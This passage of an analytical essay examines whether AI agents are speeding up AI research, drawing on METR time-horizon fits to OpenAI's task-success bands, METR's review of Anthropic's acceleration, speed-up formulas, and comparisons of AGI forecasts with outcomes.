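Naam's second claim would be much more damaging if it held up. He says that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening. But at the benchmark rate, the horizon should have doubled only about once in those four months, and noise in data like these can easily hide a factor of two.

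### A rough calculation from two bands

METR's logistic curve has two unknowns for each model, so OpenAI's two task-length bands provide just enough data to fit it for March and for October. The fit is crude because it assigns every task in a band the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours or 5.7 hours), and there is no third point to check the curve against.

In March, the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or 0.30, in the shorter band and 0.13/0.87, or 0.15, in the longer one. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is then 2.8 hours × 0.30, or about 51 minutes, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, about 13 minutes.

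In October, the odds of success were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the task length now multiplied the odds by 0.63, so β was about 0.66. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours, but the curve was so flat that the 80% horizon was only about an eighth as long, or 16 minutes.

In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, which is a doubling every 19 months. Getting from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, or about four years at the faster rate and about 15 years at the slower one.

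The 19-month figure is not very reliable. Success rates in both bands are far below 80%, so the calculation extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter band. The curve also got flatter because agents improved most on the longest tasks, where their odds of success rose 3.6-fold, compared with 2.9-fold in the shorter band. The fitted curve shows this as weakness on short tasks, which neither band contains. Kwa made the same complaint about METR's 80% horizon. Slightly worse performance on the longer tasks would have made progress look much faster. If October's success rate on them had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and it would have doubled about every six months.

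### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Some requests fail regardless of length, for example because the researcher asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool the agent needs is broken. Like faulty benchmark tasks, such requests cap the success rate at every length. If they make up more than a fifth of the total, the 80% horizon is zero.

Naam saw this problem and raised OpenAI's figure to allow for it, which gave him 16 minutes. A fit to the two bands also gives 16 minutes, but without that adjustment, so the match is a coincidence. His estimate is better grounded because he used OpenAI's month-by-month series rather than two bands.

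The next table repeats the two-band calculation under other assumptions. The second and third rows assume that a fixed share of requests in both months could not have succeeded, and they give horizons for the remaining requests. The last row assumes that the curve has the same slope in both months. This version best predicted hidden task families in Barry's tests on METR's data.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
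|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% of requests hopeless | 1 h to 3 h | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% of requests hopeless | 1 h 12 min to 4 h 8 min | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |
| Same slope in both months | 37 min to 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |

The 50% horizon doubles every three and a half to five months whichever row is right, so the benchmark trend roughly holds in real use at that success rate. The same four numbers from OpenAI are compatible with an 80% horizon that doubles every 3.5 months or every 19 months. Naam may well be right that reliability in real work is falling behind, but we can't tell from the published bands alone. Success rates for 15- and 30-minute tasks would help far more than rates for longer tasks.

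Even the 50% trend is valid only if researchers delegated comparable tasks in March and October. OpenAI itself warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Changes in the mix of tasks could push the figures either way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If, within one length band, monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of the tasks and code for serving models shrank by the same 20 points, average success at the rates above would rise by 11 percentage points with no improvement in the models. That is nearly half of the 23-point rise in the two-to-four-hour band. But OpenAI also reported that researchers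 had begun to delegate higher-level work, and harder requests of the same length would hide real improvement. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work at each length.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's, but it let METR see a good deal more. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied unreleased models' scores, data on training and computing power, headcounts, code output and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff, according to passages from its report that Zvi quotes. OpenAI's success rates describe individual jobs, whereas METR wanted to know how fast the finished models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI.

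METR estimated in a report published on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration of Anthropic's benchmark index.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of twice that rate. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. That broadly fits OpenAI's records, since an agent that fails half its assignments can still save a supervisor a lot of time.

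METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but, on METR's account, can't explain why it has lasted. The index turns upwards around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which suggests that AI contributed. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, which weakens that evidence.

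Outsiders can't check the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still can't tell where the 80% comes from.

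### Other explanations for the acceleration

Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-risk account of agents' failures, interprets the index differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The jump doesn't change the later rate of progress, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is large for a forecast. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully rule out Ord's interpretation, because total compute can grow steadily while a company puts an unusual share of it into one model. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that wasn't redacted. That may be true, but then the public argument depends on METR's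 judgement.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, which Naam thinks explains much of its acceleration. METR lists this as one possible reason the speed-up looks smaller in comparisons with other companies' models. Rodriguez says the economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This conflicts with METR less than it seems to, because AI companies spend money on running their own agents as well as on training compute. An agent that tests ten ideas overnight counts as spending in one explanation and as AI assistance in the other, so the two explanations can partly describe the same thing.

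OpenAI's models are so far a weak test of whether heavy use of agents doubles the pace of progress. If it does, they should have improved faster as well, but OpenAI's version of the index has grown only slightly faster than Epoch AI's long-run figure. However, OpenAI reports that before June 2026 its agents' total running time was still below its researchers' total working time, so most of the period the index covers came before the heavy use began. An effect on finished models would also take some months to appear. The same comparison in the spring of 2027 would be a much better test.

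Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's until recently. Its August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which the company had promised stronger security and monitoring. METR got 1.97 from the private numbers, according to Rodriguez. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's latest IPO filing says it has now crossed the threshold.

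METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to the use of a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Some acceleration at Anthropic looks well supported, at 1.4 times on the sceptical reading and about twice on METR's. That AI caused most of it is plausible, and several forecasters moved their dates forward after reading the report, but the public evidence for it is thin. The index also consists of easily checked tasks, so it can't show whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work. (The error could run the other way. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous problems.)

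### More activity than progress

Use of agents has grown far faster than any measure of their output. Infobae reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest-using 10% of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day.

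OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers are good evidence that the agents are useful, but they don't measure how much the agents speed up research, and the respondents never had to make the trade.

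Each researcher is also running more experiments, but OpenAI cautions that it has much more computing power than in 2025. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these activity figures, because the tasks agents do worst take up a growing share of people's time and become the bottleneck.

A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

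1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that figure is accurate but applies to only half of the work, the overall speed-up is 1.85 times, and it would be only 2 times even if AI did that half instantly. For an overall speed-up of 5 times, AI would have to make about 87% of the work 12 times faster. METR considers the 12-times estimate very weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

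A discussion under a post by Kwa applies the same reasoning to code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work to be useful, then the amount of useful code can at most double. A team that writes several times as much code must either be writing a lot that contributes little or have found a way to do less of the other work for each piece. One participant describes the first case, in which teams test more product ideas because code has become easy to produce, but find good ones about as often as before.

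In a METR survey from May 2026, respondents' median estimate was that AI had made them 3 times as fast, but they thought it had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). On one version of the value question, they estimated a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR's 50% horizon grew about 12-fold over roughly the same year. Self-reports have been wrong before, as the first developer trial showed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had that trial in mind.

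AI has helped researchers least with deciding what to try. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, credited people with all the central ideas. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

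## Forecasts compared with outcomes, and the predictions that separate the views

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. If METR's trend continues, those doublings would take about 14 months at a doubling time of 4 months and 24 months at 7, so models would reach a one-month horizon between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. METR's 2025 paper, which used the slower long-run trend, forecast this for 2030.

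A model that completes half of all month-long software tasks isn't AGI on any of the definitions in use, and might not even replace a company's programmers. To date either milestone, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon it requires and whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and every later one takes g times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

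T = d × (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g) months,

or simply d × n if g is 1. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026, with a first doubling of 4 months.

| 80% horizon required | Each doubling 10% quicker | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | October 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| One working year | May 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
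| Three working years | July 2028 | December 2029 | May 2032 |

Raising the requirement from one year to three delays the forecast date by only two months if doublings get quicker, but by 16 months if they get slower. In the quicker case, all the remaining doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029.

The AI Futures Project's model has a setting of this kind, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", but it measures progress in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months. In his note for METR, Kwa warns that changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that we have little data on it.

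He does see a good argument that doublings will eventually get quicker, because an AGI would have an infinite horizon. Cotra gives a more concrete argument in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project, and she suspects that many longer projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs the whole picture might itself be a two-month task.

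Because nobody knows the right horizon, Lifland and colleagues switched in August to a quantity they prefer, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time to an Automated Coder is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift and U the uplift required. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. With the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, the date would be September 2027. With 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, it would be the spring of 2030. The method replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. It also gives dates close to those from time horizons and from revenue, which the forecasters find encouraging, but all three methods only set one input of the same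 model and share its other assumptions.

### How earlier forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later she gave this up as much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed over 100 hours instead. The correction may turn out worse than the original. METR's November update reportedly puts recent models at about one working week, which is at the top of her January range, and getting from there to 100 hours would take almost five months at the current pace. (The tasks have changed since January, so neither comparison is exact.)

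Forecasting panels underestimated progress on the benchmarks by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. Most of its members expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the public. The best model scored 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

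The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

These misses are less independent than they look. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the faster and the slower trend. That one mistake would have made a forecaster wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath and the time horizon. The questions also focus on tests and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His review is good evidence that people underestimate growth on benchmarks,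 but much weaker evidence about whether that growth carries over to other work.

The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 it put the pace at 70–90%. At those later rates, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its publication in April 2025 would arrive after 27 to 34 months, between July 2027 and February 2028. The 2025 estimate was low partly because AI Futures Project members had overestimated how much AI speeds up coding, as METR's first developer trial hadn't come out yet. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion.

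*AI 2027* also used an earlier date than its lead author's median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion but had a median of 2028. His median was later because delays have no upper limit. In his August forecast for an Automated Coder, the 10th percentile is 10 months before the median and the 90th is 29 months after it.

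His dates next moved later, and then earlier. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had, and in January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted him as expecting "around 2030". His median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and to November 2027 in August. A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move in both directions, but a median that shifts by two years in about eight months is a poor basis for any plan that depends on the exact year.

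In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the delay as vindication and declared that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That prediction is still open. At least one of his other predictions was wrong, since Todd reports that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast of the breakthrough in mathematics as "pure fantasy".

Marcus has done better against Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk forecast AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" even sooner, by early 2027, and Redwood Research examines that forecast in *What's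 up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Todd finds that company leaders have on average been only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress in one respect and underestimated it in another. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached between two and four hours. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

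### Forecasts as of November 2026

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (August) | Automated Coder | median November 2027; 80% range January 2027 to April 2030 | development as fast as technically feasible |
| Halstead (August) | Automated Coder | median January 2029; January 2027 to January 2050 | same |
| Lifland (August) | Automated Coder | median January 2030; June 2027 to October 2070 | same |
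| AI Futures Project (November) | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (November) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | same |
| Zvi (November) | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% in 2027, but not far under | none stated |
| Musk (August) | superhuman at anything digital | by the end of 2027 | none stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (spring) | better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | arrival before 2100 |

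The August rows are already out of date. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after reading METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting, but he would still be surprised if nobody came close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

In November Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of estimating when that milestone will be reached. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gives late 2027, and extending recent progress in research taste (the ability to choose good ideas and experiments) gives July or September 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running their full model and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November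 2026.

In August, even that model's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When so few runs match a measurement, the model, the measurement or both may be wrong. Keeping only the runs that fit assumes the measurement is right. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times. Several of the other methods also use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts.

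The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are more than 20 years apart, and much of that gap comes from their different milestones. An Automated Coder has to do only one job, in which programs can check much of the work and which developers have strong reason to train for. The panel's AGI also has to cover occupations with little training data or no quick way to tell good work from bad, so it doesn't arrive until AI can do the last of them. The same person can expect automated coding relatively early and broader capabilities relatively late. In a comment under the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Greenblatt puts the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland does but Top-Expert-Dominating AI later.

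The gap is wider because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately holds development back, while the panel has to allow for regulation, war or a shortage of money. But the different definitions and conditions can't explain the whole gap. If automated researchers quickly work out how to automate the remaining occupations, as the AI Futures Project expects, the harder definition adds only a short delay. People who expect 2050 must therefore doubt that the feedback loop will start soon, or that it will spread to other occupations so quickly.

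### What each side would expect to see

Several participants have proposed tests. Naam wants companies to compete in publishing records of real use. Marcus asks for results at 95% and 99% success rates. In late 2024 he also proposed ten challenges to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could meet some of them, while others would take exceptional ability.

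In a study published by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters said which results would change their minds about whether AI progress would triple in speed. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median probabilities of this speedup would be 20.5% and 18%, respectively, and the two groups would be closer together. They would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027.

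The next table lists six observations that could separate the views. Where neither side has stated a prediction, the entries are inferred from their arguments.

| Observation | If AGI is near | If it is far off | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in company records, for a fixed mix of work | doubles every four months or so | grows much more slowly, and the gap to benchmarks widens | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with outside auditors |
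| Scores on fresh private tasks unlike common training exercises | close to scores on older tasks of equal length | clearly lower with each new generation | METR, Epoch AI |
| Realistic paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index | acceptable work on most projects within a few years | a plateau once models can do the tidier projects | Center for AI Safety, with human evaluators |
| Judgement in month-long open-ended research | AI beats human researchers | competent engineering, but experts reject the conclusions | METR, with research groups that hold unpublished results |
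| Unattended work at 95% and 99% success | these horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizon | they stay at minutes | an evaluator with hundreds of varied tasks per length band |
| Output instead of activity | finished models improve faster at every company that uses agents heavily | agent use multiplies while models improve at the old rate | Epoch AI from public scores, METR from inside |

Evidence is already available for the third row. In May, Marcus predicted that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index. No score under that name has appeared, so the prediction is formally unresolved, but a later Anthropic model's score suggests that he was right. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and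 it would have needed to succeed on 13 of the remaining 22 to reach 20%.

Marcus's opponents can also cite this number as evidence of fast growth, since the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored about 4%, and the best score when the index launched in October 2025 was 2.5%. The prediction of under 20% allowed for scores well above the record at the time, so its success is only weak evidence against fast growth. A forecast of the score at the end of 2027 would separate the two sides better.

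On the index, AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about two and a half, partly because they couldn't operate the professional software needed to inspect the files. OpenAI's records also rely on an AI classifier, which may do better on code than on three-dimensional models. The same factors won't necessarily apply, but experts should recheck a random sample of its classifications before anyone treats the first row of the table as settled.

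Outside evaluators also need access, which depends on company policy. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR much the same access as its own employees. For the first and last rows, an evaluator would also need the right to publish its findings.

### How much one result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these observations before the results come in. In terms of odds,

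odds after = odds before × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if it is far off).

A result changes opinion only if it is much more likely under one view than under the other. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance, or odds of 0.43, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Result within a year | Probability if automation is near | Probability if it isn't | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
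|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models saturate another hard, automatically scored benchmark | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |
| The 80% horizon in real use doubles three times | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

Another saturated benchmark raises the estimate by only two points, because both sides expect it. Naam and Marcus accept that scores on tidy tasks rise quickly. Only a failure to saturate would be informative, and it is unlikely on either view. Five saturated benchmarks would raise the estimate to 43% if they were independent, but the same improvement in training can saturate all five, in which case the other four add little to the first.

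Three doublings of the 80% horizon in real use would multiply the odds by six, because growth that fast is unlikely on Naam's account. Not seeing them would roughly halve the estimate.

Such a rise is weaker evidence if the company measures it poorly. Suppose the company changes its method halfway through the year, researchers start delegating easier work, and an AI model grades the results. Three apparent doublings might then have a 30% chance of appearing even if automation is far off. The odds would only double, and the estimate would rise to 46% instead of 72%.
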